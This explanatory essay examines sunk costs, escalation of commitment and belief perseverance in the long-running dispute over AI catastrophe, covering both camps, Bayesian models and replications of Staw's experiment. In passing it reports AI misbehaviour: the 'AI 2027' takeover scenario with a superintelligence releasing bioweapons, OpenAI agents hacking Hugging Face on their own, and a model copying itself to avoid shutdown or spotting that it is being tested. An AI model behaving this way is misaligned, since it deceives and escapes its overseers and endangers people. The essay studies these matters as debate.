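# Escalation of commitment and belief perseverance in long-held views of AI risk

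## The dispute over AI catastrophe and what people have invested in it

For more than twenty years, some researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humanity. Others regard that fear as baseless. Many people in both camps have held the same view for a decade or longer and have built careers, companies, friendships and public reputations on it. Psychologists who study sunk costs and belief perseverance have found that such investments can make people slow to change course or change their minds. It is harder to establish whether that has happened in the dispute over AI, and to whom, since a person may also hold a view for ten years because it is right.

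### The alarmed view

The alarmed view is that advanced AI carries a substantial risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, state it most bluntly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody knows how to make such a system's aims match human interests, which researchers call the alignment problem. They conclude that loss of control is the default outcome of building one, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Their prediction is limited to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", a condition quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If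 Someone Builds It Will We All Die*.

Others in the camp give widely differing probabilities. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has said between one in five and one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 to warn about the technology, says about 80%, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Someone at 80% could halve that estimate and still be firmly in the alarmed camp, so knowing only which camp a person is in can hide changes in their estimate.

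Kokotajlo and Alexander also helped write "AI 2027", the best-known account of how an AI catastrophe might happen, published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI behaves well until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in mid-2030, it decides the remaining humans are in its way and releases biological weapons in major cities. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the passage at length to dispute it.

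### Two forms of the dismissive view

The dismissive view is that this risk is negligible. People arrive there by two routes that have little in common.

One belief in this dispute is that AI is weak, or that its makers overhype it. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine, that doing so would take many technical innovations beyond today's systems, and that it may be impossible. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her view, a program that predicts protein shapes and one that plays chess are separate tools, and their shared label creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when there is no such thing for anyone to build. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026),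 in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, group "doomers" (the alarmed) with "boosters" (enthusiasts) because both believe that autonomous and powerful AI is on its way.

The other route grants that AI is powerful and holds that people can manage it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took this position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They argue that researchers must invent a method, companies must turn it into products, and people and organisations must then change how they work to use them, and that each stage limits how fast AI can spread. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. If AI spreads in the same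 way, institutions have decades to adapt, and humans stay in charge, with controlling AI becoming a growing share of their work. The dismissive label fits Narayanan and Kapoor only loosely, because they describe what they consider the median outcome, do not estimate the probability of catastrophe, and want society to become more resilient to catastrophic risks.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", responds point by point to the view that AI is manageable. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that humans can control AI safely without first aligning it. The last claim is probably the most deeply disputed, because the whole case that AI is manageable depends on it.

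One person can hold both forms at once. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's systems. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he told an audience in Seoul that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft.

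Both forms of dismissal concern extinction and permanent loss of control, and neither implies that AI is harmless. Newport believes the pursuit of superintelligence can do damage even if it fails. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous", but the subtitle describes the dangers of AI as real.

### Capability claims and risk claims

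The dismissive view can rest on a capability claim, about what AI can or will do, or on a risk claim, about whether it will cause a catastrophe. If a machine proves a famous theorem, that counts against the claim that AI is weak, but hardly affects the claim that society would absorb a powerful AI slowly.

There has been a great deal of such news. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, collects some of it. The research organisation METR measures AI by how long a skilled human would need for the software tasks that it completes half the time. That time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous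 open problem in mathematics. Many sceptical claims about AI's capabilities now look wrong. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls a 2022 debate over language models that could not add one trophy to two, a problem that the next generation of models could solve.

The catastrophe has not happened, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. "AI 2027" does not place the end of humanity before 2030, and Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. Both camps could have predicted that humanity would still be alive in December 2026, and most of what they disagree about is still in the future.

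Being right about AI capabilities does not make someone right about AI risk, as Marcus (2026) shows in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. He writes that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, an argument would still be needed to show that every human would die, and he has never seen anyone make that argument with sophistication. He may be wrong about this, but he could accept nearly every claim that people alarmed about AI have made about its capabilities and still hold his conclusion.

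Still, the separation is not total. People who were calm only because they thought AI was weak lose that reason when they see evidence that it is strong. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments concern how fast and how much AI will change the world and do not dispute the direction of that change. He concludes that sceptics have to accept that the alarmed might be right.

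### What each side has at stake

The plainest investment is years of work. Yudkowsky has spent two decades arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) notes, and LeCun has spent years rejecting such warnings after a career in the technology they concern. LeCun's two fellow laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had comparable careers behind them and both turned to public warning in 2023, so training in a field does not fix what a person thinks of its dangers. Nor does a large stake need decades to build up. Jacob Tsimerman announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety, a decision described by Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*

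People on both sides of the dispute have had money at stake. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in equity. LeCun runs an AI company, AMI Labs, that Alexander values at $3 billion. Only Kokotajlo's case involves a past investment. LeCun has an ordinary interest in the future, since a political decision to slow AI could hurt his business, and that calls for a different explanation.

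Friendships are harder to document, but the social networks are visible. Williams attributes the expectation of imminent superintelligence to AI workers and two overlapping communities: the rationalists, who gather largely online around methods of clear thinking, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. There are family ties too. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. On the other side, eNCA describes the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks as part of a group aligned both personally and philosophically with the technology financier Peter Thiel. That group describes people alarmed about AI as a doomsday "cult". Changing sides might strain personal relationships in either circle.

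People have also published forecasts. "AI 2027" appeared under its authors' names, and its title contains the year they described at publication as the single most likely. Pinker set out his scepticism in a 2018 book, *Enlightenment Now*, and defended that scepticism eight years later in an essay with a listed reading time of 52 minutes.

Organisations can be more committed to a view than individuals, because the view may be the reason they exist. MIRI describes its recent turn as a move towards "raising an alarm" about the race to superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research non-profit with four founding theses. One is that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. Two of the founders had already publicly committed themselves to the idea. In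 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called their original essay the most influential thing either had done, renamed their newsletter after it and promised a book. The guide also has a section on how hard it is to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

Each camp readily points to the other's stakes. Accelerationists, who want AI built faster, accuse people alarmed about AI of serving companies that hope to crush rivals through regulation. Marcus guesses that the alarmed camp has raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. eNCA observes that the accelerationists make their fortunes from the technology's success. Even if all of this is accurate, it doesn't show whether a stake changed anyone's mind, since people also take jobs and found institutes because of what they already believe.

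### Five terms from psychology

A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. A researcher who has worked for ten years on preventing AI catastrophe can't get those years back, whether she stays in the field or leaves. The textbook rule is that only future costs and benefits should affect her decision, and she commits the sunk-cost fallacy if she counts the ten years themselves as a reason to stay.

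*Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a course of action after bad results, because of what you have already put in or because you chose the course yourself. A foundation that doubles its AI safety budget after a run of successes is therefore not escalating in this sense. The term is hard to apply here largely because the two camps disagree about what a bad result would be.

*Belief perseverance* means keeping a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited, which is narrower than stubbornness. A possible example is a sceptic who decided in 2022 that AI was no threat because language models failed at arithmetic. She now accepts that they can do arithmetic but feels exactly as sure as before, even though she has found no other reasons for her view. Another is someone who was frightened by one particular argument, later saw it fail, and stayed just as frightened.

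*Biased assimilation* means judging evidence more leniently when it supports what one already believes. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini that the episode was "totally preventable" and that the agents had done what people asked of them inside badly designed enclosures. Gowers, who was still making up his mind about extinction risk, found parts of it disturbing. Their different reactions do not show that either man was biased. To show bias, an investigator would need to find that a person judged unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence of equal quality.

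*Identity-protective cognition* means reasoning towards the conclusion that keeps a person in good standing with a group they belong to. People can do this without having put money or effort into a belief, provided they care about the group's good opinion and the belief marks its members. Gowers describes a related motive. Although he had little invested in dismissing extinction risk, he had actively resisted thinking about it because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow if he came to believe in it.

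Sunk cost and escalation of commitment concern what people do, while belief perseverance, biased assimilation and identity-protective cognition concern what they think. A manager may keep funding a project she expects to fail, to save face or to put off an unpleasant meeting, so an experiment showing that she keeps spending does not show that she believes in the project. In the AI dispute, Hubinger thinks AI may well kill everyone but works for Anthropic, which builds it. He can defend this on the ground that Anthropic is trying its best, but nobody could infer his estimate of the risk from his job. Applying a finding about spending to belief therefore requires a further argument. One possibility is that people come to believe in a project to justify what they have spent on it, but that claim also needs testing.

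Observers already draw opposite conclusions from how long someone has held a view. Alexander credits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Amodei had a company to promote. A week or so earlier, Alexander had called Pinker "stubborn" for doubting since 2019 that AI would become much more intelligent. Both judgements may be fair, but the length of time settles only Amodei's sincerity, since his belief cannot have begun as marketing for a company that did not yet exist. Alexander's case against Pinker rests on failed predictions. This leaves open what anyone else can infer from the fact alone that a person has held the same view of AI risk for ten years.

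## When sticking to a view or a project is rational

Someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years may be continuing only because she has already invested so much time. She may also have sound reasons to continue, including some that come from those ten years of work. Economists and philosophers have described several such reasons, but most apply to projects and not to beliefs.

### Past investment and the decision to continue

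Under the standard rule, only future costs and benefits count. Suppose you paid $100 for an opera ticket that you can't return, and on the night you would rather stay at home. The $100 is gone either way, so you should stay at home. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* gives a test for whether someone has broken this rule. You honour a sunk cost if you choose one option but would have chosen the other had you not spent the money, with everything else held fixed. So if you go to the opera, but would have stayed at home had you found the ticket in the street, you are honouring the sunk cost.

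A researcher ten years into a career in AI safety may begin to suspect that she would do more good in public health. The condition that everything else stays fixed matters here, because those ten years have given her technical skill, contacts in the field and a name that funders recognise. Much of this would lose its value if she moved, and the standard rule already lets her count that loss because it lies in the future. To apply Doody's test, she has to imagine waking up this morning with the same skills, contacts and age, without having spent any time or effort to get them. If she would still choose AI safety, she isn't honouring sunk costs, even if she appears to be. She might put the chance of a catastrophe at only 5% and stay because so many lives are at stake. A critic of the alarmed view who has a readership and ten years' knowledge of the field could pass the same test.

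Even people who let past spending sway them may be acting rationally. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that this is true in a broad range of situations, because past spending provides information, changing course affects reputation, and money and time are limited.

Time limits are the easiest to see in the researcher's case. At 25 she could have trained as an epidemiologist and had forty years to use the training. At 35 she would have thirty, and she may have a mortgage that rules out three years on a student's income. She stays because retraining is no longer an option, even though her earlier choice ruled it out.

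Past spending can also inform people who have forgotten why they started. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely model an investor who can't recall all his reasons for starting a project but still knows what he paid. He would have paid a high price only for something that looked promising, so he can treat the price as a clue to future profits. If our researcher turned down a much better-paid job to enter AI safety, she can infer that the case looked strong to her at the time. But this clue is weak, because people who argue about AI risk have usually written their reasons down, and she can reread hers. She also formed those reasons before today's systems existed, and what she has since seen those systems do should count for far more than her earlier willingness to take a pay cut.

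Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie suggest that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete, meaning that they can't rank some of their options, according to a summary by the business school IESE. Someone who can't rank two careers still has to pick one, and she can then sensibly stick with it for the sake of consistency. Otherwise she might switch every year and finish nothing. But this reason no longer applies once she thinks the other career is clearly better.

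Prindle Institute (2022) points out that a known tendency to honour sunk costs can be useful. In its example, buying a concert ticket in advance makes you more likely to go and can convince a doubtful friend that you will. A funder might similarly prefer a researcher who won't leave after one bad year.

Doody takes the point about reputation further with the idea of diachronic misfortune, which you suffer when a series of your decisions leaves you worse off, by your own standards, than different decisions would have. Even if you did everything right and were just unlucky, other people may take it as a sign of bad judgement or fickle wants, and people choose their teammates partly on such signs. Doody argues that this is why people want to be able to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves, and that it's reasonable to act on that desire. Going to the opera keeps the story intact,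 because nobody else can see that you would rather be at home. The theory also explains why people sometimes feel no pressure to get their money's worth. A camper who rents an expensive raincoat for a weekend that turns out sunny doesn't wear it anyway, because everybody can see that he didn't need it.

AI risk is closer to the opera example than the raincoat example, because nobody can simply look and see whether superintelligence will be safe. A researcher who has lost faith in the field could hide it for decades, and so could a sceptic who has privately begun to worry. If Doody is right, both may be acting reasonably. In that case, outsiders learn less from the fact that either has kept the same public position, because a reasonable person might keep it even after ceasing to believe it.

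One objection is that Doody has changed the subject. If unused opera tickets exploded, it would be rational to go, but only to avoid the explosion, and the $100 spent on the tickets would be irrelevant. Doody replies that the connection is much closer in his own theory, because having spent the money is what makes staying at home look like a mistake. He concedes that the textbooks are right about anyone who only wants to make money. He should probably concede something similar about charities. Donors to an AI safety institute gave their money to reduce a risk, and a director who continues a failing programme to protect her own story is spending it on something they never agreed to fund.

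Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, offered a less self-interested defence of honouring sunk costs in 2004. He argued that what people do now can change what a past effort amounted to. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of someone who prefers that the sacrifices others made for a good cause should not be in vain. The researcher might feel this about a colleague who gave up a better career to join her, or about her own ten years. This preference resembles wanting to keep a promise to someone who has died, which few people would call irrational.

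This defence depends on the cause being a good one, because the researcher's years can only have helped to prevent a catastrophe if there was one to prevent. Doody raises a related doubt using the example of opera tickets. Some people buy a ticket to make themselves go, while others are betting that they will feel like going. He finds it unclear why a wish to redeem the purchase should move the second group once they have lost the bet. Entering AI safety is usually closer to a bet. If someone joined because she thought the danger was probably real, and now thinks it isn't, another ten years of work can't redeem the years she has already spent.

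### How much evidence lies behind a belief

None of these reasons bears on whether AI is dangerous, and ten years of effort is not evidence about AI. But people who work on a question that long usually gather evidence along the way, and a large body of evidence can justify being both confident and slow to change one's mind.

In a simple model, two engineers, a newcomer and a veteran, each think there is a 90% chance that a safeguard will hold in its next test. The newcomer has seen it hold in nine of ten tests, and the veteran in ninety of a hundred. We can represent each engineer's belief with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which spreads probability over all possible success rates between 0 and 1. If we ignore what they believed before the first test, *a* is the number of successes, *b* is the number of failures, and the probability of success next time is *a*/(*a* + *b*).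 The newcomer has Beta(9,1) and the veteran Beta(90,10), so both probabilities are 90%.

Then the safeguard fails five times in a row. The newcomer moves to Beta(9,6) and the veteran to Beta(90,15), so their new probabilities are:

- Newcomer: 9/15 = 60%
- Veteran: 90/105 ≈ 86%

It would take fifty straight failures to lower the veteran's probability to 60%. His estimate is resilient, meaning that new evidence moves it little because it already rests on so much evidence. Someone who saw only his reaction to the five failures might mistake this resilience for stubbornness.

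But suppose the veteran has heard about only ten tests, ten times each, from colleagues, at conferences and in newsletters, and has counted the reports as a hundred separate tests. He should have held Beta(9,1) before the five new failures, and should now be at 60%, like the newcomer. He may find the mistake hard to notice because he remembers a hundred separate occasions on which he learned something about the safeguard. The same can happen with arguments. Someone who spends ten years in one community may hear ten arguments ten times each and feel as though she has heard a hundred different ones.

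Even partial repetition reduces how much a set of observations can tell us. If every pair among *n* observations has a correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent observations for estimating the success rate. A hundred observations with a correlation of only 0.09 are therefore worth about ten independent ones. Essays by people who learned the subject from the same few books could easily be that correlated, as could sceptical articles that all rely on the same episodes from economic history.

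The model fits AI risk badly in other ways. The engineers are predicting the next of many similar tests, whereas human extinction could happen only once, and nobody has records of other civilisations that built superintelligence. The model also gives every observation the same weight. In a real dispute, one good argument can outweigh a hundred poor ones, and one false premise can undermine ten arguments that share it. The systems under test also keep changing. A thousand tests may reveal a great deal about today's AI but very little about a superintelligence if the two would behave differently, and the camps disagree about whether they would. So nobody can calculate how much a given piece of news should change a person's estimate of AI risk. One can still ask a confident veteran in either camp how many of his reasons are independent of each other.

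### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

A veteran of the AI risk debate who counts each reason only once may still have collected an unrepresentative set of reasons. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly tries to explain a laboratory finding that people on opposite sides of a question can read the same mixed evidence and end up further apart.

One possible explanation is dogmatism. A dogmatist reasons that because his belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so he may ignore it. But given the new evidence, he may no longer be justified in holding the belief he is using to dismiss it. His method would also make his opinions depend on the order in which he happens to encounter evidence. If he consulted two equally reliable experts who disagreed, he would believe whichever one he visited first.

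The people in the experiments instead paid more attention to the evidence against their views, and many of the flaws they found in it were real. Kelly illustrates the difference by imagining that Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, is convinced that the soul is not immortal. Socrates gives him an argument that it is. If Cebes rejects the argument simply because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is a dogmatist. But if his doubt leads him to study the argument closely, and he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses, he has a good reason to reject it, just as good as if a believer in immortality had found the mistake.

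People also search harder for other explanations when a fact seems to count against their view. This matters because how strongly a fact supports a theory depends on which rival explanations they know about. Darwin weakened the argument that living things must have a designer partly by offering another explanation of why they fit their surroundings so well.

Suppose a laboratory reports that an AI model tried to copy itself elsewhere when it learned of plans to shut it down. Someone already alarmed about AI risk has an explanation and may look no further. A sceptic looks for a different explanation, and perhaps finds that the instructions had more or less invited the behaviour. When a later model passes the same test perfectly, the sceptic is satisfied, and the alarmed reader asks whether the model had recognised that it was in a test. Both have done honest work, and both may be right. After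 ten years of this, each knows many real weaknesses in the other side's evidence but few in their own side's.

Kelly does not think it is irrational to spend more time scrutinizing evidence against one's view than evidence for it. Time is limited, and scientists too spend more of it on anomalies than on facts their theories already explain. Two people who have seen the same data but thought of different explanations also differ in their evidence in a broad sense, so they can reasonably reach different conclusions. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that even ideally rational agents can move apart on shared evidence, even when the supply of it is endless. So the two camps could drift apart over AI without either being at fault.

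But Kelly also concludes that you should lower your confidence once you know that your past beliefs have probably tilted the evidence you now have. He compares this to having a single informant about a man called Leopold. If the informant passes on only bad news, you are reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you learn that the informant has been leaving out the good news, and then you have to adjust your opinion. The worry is greater for people who now think their original reasons were poor. They may feel safe because they have since found better ones, but their early belief may have steered them towards those reasons and away from equally good ones on the other side. The sceptic who first dismissed AI over its arithmetic would be in that position if she later built a more sophisticated case.

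Kelly's advice is hard to apply because he doesn't say how large the correction should be. Somebody could go from 95% to 94% confidence and claim to have followed it. His comparison with science is also open to question, as he partly admits, because a theory in a mature science may have earned a trust that one person's outlook has not. A person thinking alone also lacks the rivals who check whatever a scientist neglects. Neither view of AI catastrophe has the record of a mature scientific theory, so the comparison is a weaker defense for both camps than for physicists. A more practical remedy might be to spend as much time looking for flaws in welcome findings as in unwelcome ones.

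### Grit and the threshold for giving up

Some philosophers think a committed person may legitimately be slower than an outsider to lose confidence. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, observe that people often abandon hard goals because they stop believing they can succeed, though the goals may still seem as valuable as ever. Grit must therefore include, besides willpower, some ability to stay confident through setbacks. That seems irrational, because setbacks are evidence that one may fail.

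Their solution is that the evidence about a distant goal often permits more than one reasonable conclusion. Within that range, a person may use a standard of evidence that helps her finish difficult things. A student who hasn't yet chosen a subject can rule out English after one disastrous grade, since physics or political science would suit her just as well. Once she has committed to physics, she may require much stronger evidence than one bad exam before concluding that she can't do it. She still responds to the bad exam by changing how she studies and keeping track of further failures, and if they mount up, she eventually lowers her confidence sharply. Committing to a hopeless goal doesn't make it reasonable. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes can't reasonably expect a career in athletics just because she has resolved to have one.

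The higher threshold applies only to beliefs about whether one's own efforts will succeed. An AI safety researcher may therefore keep believing, through a run of failed experiments, that her technique for controlling AI will work. Morton and Paul's argument doesn't justify her being slow to lower her estimate of the danger. If anything, grit should lower that estimate, since the more she believes that people like her can solve the problem, the less likely she should think a catastrophe is. The argument also doesn't extend the higher threshold to her funders, who are in the position of the impartial observer and don't need protection from despair.

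Berislav Marušić objects that the account leaves out the most important condition, which is that a person's efforts affect whether she succeeds. *No Grit without Freedom (2022)* compares a graduate student who keeps trying to publish in a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. Their odds might be similar, and both might have committed themselves, yet it is easy to see the student as rational and very hard to see the gambler that way. Marušić's explanation is that only the student meets this condition.

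He also finds an odd consequence of Morton and Paul's rule that the higher threshold applies only to new evidence. The less someone considered the odds before committing, the more of the evidence will be new to her afterwards, and the more room she will have to be gritty. A young man who joined an AI company or a protest movement without reading anything would get more latitude than a colleague who had first studied the question for a year. The gritty person also can't easily defend herself to an impartial observer who asks why she expects to succeed where others have failed. Her true answer is that she uses a higher threshold because she has made a commitment, which is no evidence that she will succeed.

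A researcher can affect whether she completes a safety technique, but she has hardly any influence over whether machines far more intelligent than humans would be dangerous without it. A sceptic has no influence over whether they would be harmless. On that question, both should reason like someone watching the slot machine in Marušić's gambler example.

### When a protected theory earns its protection

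Whole schools of thought also protect their main ideas from contrary evidence. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, argued in 1970 that successful sciences had always done so. He described science as a contest between research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its followers refuse to give up. A protective belt of supporting assumptions surrounds the core, and followers change these assumptions when predictions fail.

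The hard core of Newton's programme was his laws of motion and gravity. When astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as those laws predicted, they kept the laws and changed an assumption in the protective belt, supposing that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 they looked where the calculations placed it and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed from the predictions, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan. No one found it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a different theory of gravity.

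Lakatos would say that protecting the core was reasonable in both cases, and would judge a programme by what the changes to its belt achieve over time. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new and surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its followers only adjust it to fit facts that others have already found.

Both camps can be described in these terms. The hard core of the alarmed view might be that a superintelligence built without a solution to alignment would take control. Dates, and guesses about which kind of AI will reach superintelligence first, belong to the belt. Merely replacing a failed date with a later one is a degenerating move. The move is progressive if someone revises her account of how AI systems learn and, on that basis, correctly predicts that they will deceive their testers under conditions nobody has yet tried.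 For those who think AI manageable, the core might be that institutions will absorb the technology slowly enough to stay in charge. A sceptic who answers each new ability of AI by saying that it was never a sign of intelligence is making a degenerating move. Naming an industry in advance and correctly predicting that it will take ten years to reorganise around AI would be progressive.

A prediction counts for little in a programme's favour if the rival camp would have made it too. People who are alarmed about AI and people who think it manageable can both expect it to keep improving, so its improvement doesn't favour either programme. People may also wrongly credit a programme's core with successes that belong to its belt, such as a run of good forecasts about AI's abilities.

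Lakatos set no time limit either. He allowed that a degenerating programme might recover, and that a scientist could rationally stay with one if she was honest about its record. Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard which lets people wait indefinitely never requires anyone to stop. This is a serious problem in a dispute whose central event may be decades away or may never come. Lakatos's criterion works better for comparing the two camps' records so far than for deciding when a particular person should give up.

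### Why a field may need stubborn people

A researcher can be too stubborn for her own good and still be useful to her field. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued this in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990). Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. The better one has a 60% chance of success with five people on it, and adding more people doesn't help. The worse one has a 20% chance with five people. If everyone joins the better approach, the field has a 60% chance of success. If they split evenly and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8), or 68%. The field therefore does better when half the researchers work on the approach they can all see is less promising. Kitcher pointed out that ambition might lead some researchers to the worse approach, since they would have fewer competitors for the credit.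 Stubbornness might also lead researchers to work on it.

Kevin Zollman's "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010) showed how a field can lose a good idea when nobody sticks with it. His simulated scientists have beliefs represented by beta distributions, like the two engineers'. They choose between two methods, use whichever looks better, and share their results. After a run of unlucky results, all of them may drop the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman thought something like this had happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined more than a thousand biopsies and found no bacteria, and most researchers abandoned the bacterial hypothesis for decades. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

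Groups in Zollman's simulations found the better method more often if their members either started with stronger opinions or saw fewer of one another's results. Combining the two was harmful, because opinionated scientists who rarely heard from each other could stay divided for far too long. The same could happen to two camps that mostly read their own side. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that sharing less helps mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the two methods are almost equally good and the scientists have little data.

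By this reasoning, it was probably worth having a few people study AI catastrophe when almost everyone else thought the idea absurd, and it's worth having capable critics of the idea now. But while scientists can pursue two theories at once, governments sometimes have to choose, because the world can't both build a superintelligence and refrain from building one. And a stubborn person isn't more likely to be right because her field benefits from her. Kitcher's argument only requires somebody to work on the less promising approach, and she can do that while believing it will probably fail.

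## Laboratory experiments on sunk costs and escalation

Our researcher with ten years in AI safety may have sound reasons to stay, so her staying is weak evidence that she is influenced by the time she has already spent. Psychologists avoid this problem by using invented projects in experiments. They randomly assign who has already invested in a project, try to keep its prospects the same for everyone, and see who continues.

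### Staw's experiment and its replications

In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw gave 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois the case file of an invented company. Some chose which of its two divisions, consumer or industrial, should get $10 million. Half of these students then read five years of results in which the chosen division had recovered while the other kept declining, and half read the reverse. Finally they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The remaining students made only this last decision, after reading that another financial officer had made the first one.

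Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million students gave to the division that had received the earlier money. Students who had picked the division themselves and then seen it fail gave it $13.07 million on average. No other group averaged more than $9.43 million. Responsibility and failure together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and this interaction made the paper famous. Staw attributed it to self-justification, in which people put more money into a failing choice to avoid admitting that they chose badly.

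Later attempts to repeat the result have had little success. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever project looked more promising. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that study as a failed replication and one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed, because the first of its two experiments found no evidence of stability over time.

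The most informative attempt is *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025). It followed Staw's materials closely and analysed answers from 400 people recruited online. The averages below are in millions of dollars, out of a total of 20.

| Study and results | Chose the division themselves | Inherited someone else's choice |
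|---|---|---|
| Staw, after bad results | 13.07 | 9.43 |
| Staw, after good results | 9.18 | 8.35 |
| Dhanda and colleagues, after bad results | 8.41 | 6.99 |
| Dhanda and colleagues, after good results | 11.49 | 9.02 |

People in the newer study favoured the division they had chosen. After bad results, they gave it $1.42 million more than people who had inherited the choice, and after good results, $2.47 million more. But after bad results they gave it about $3 million less than after good ones, and moved most of the money to the other division.

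If Staw's account is right, the gap between choosers and inheritors should be wider after failure than after success. Here it was $1.05 million narrower. Dhanda and colleagues report that this difference could easily be chance (*F*(1,396) = 1.20, *p* = 0.273), and their averages and standard deviations reproduce that figure if the four groups were equal in size. The same numbers give a 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap, from about $2.9 million narrower to $0.8 million wider. In Staw's data the gap was $2.8 million wider after failure, which is well above the top of that interval, so the new data are hard to reconcile with an interaction as large as the original.

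The remaining effect is a preference for one's own choice, which could have an innocent explanation. Someone who picked the consumer division presumably thought it the better prospect and may still think so after reading a page of disappointing figures, whereas someone who inherited the choice never formed that opinion. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2009 that people's existing preferences explain much of what looked like a need to justify themselves. Similarly, people who chose to work on AI safety, or to write against it, would probably rate that choice more highly than people assigned to it at random, even if nobody were defending a mistake.

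Dhanda and colleagues also repeated a 2007 experiment about a $10 bet on whether a bus would come soon. In the original experiment, people were keener to continue the bet if they had started it themselves. In the new sample of 568, having started it made no detectable difference.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aeroplane

Staw varied who had made the first decision but always set the sum already spent at $10 million. In "The Psychology of Sunk Cost" (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer varied the amount spent. They gave randomly chosen buyers of season tickets at a university theatre an unexpected discount. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid the full $15 saw about four of the five plays, and people with a discount saw about three and a third. The groups did not reliably differ in the second half.

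They also asked people to imagine running an airline company that had spent 90% of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar couldn't detect. A rival then began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 people, 41 said the company should spend the last million finishing its own plane. Another group read about the same two planes, but in their version an employee had only just suggested building the company's plane, and only 10 of 60 wanted to spend the million on it.

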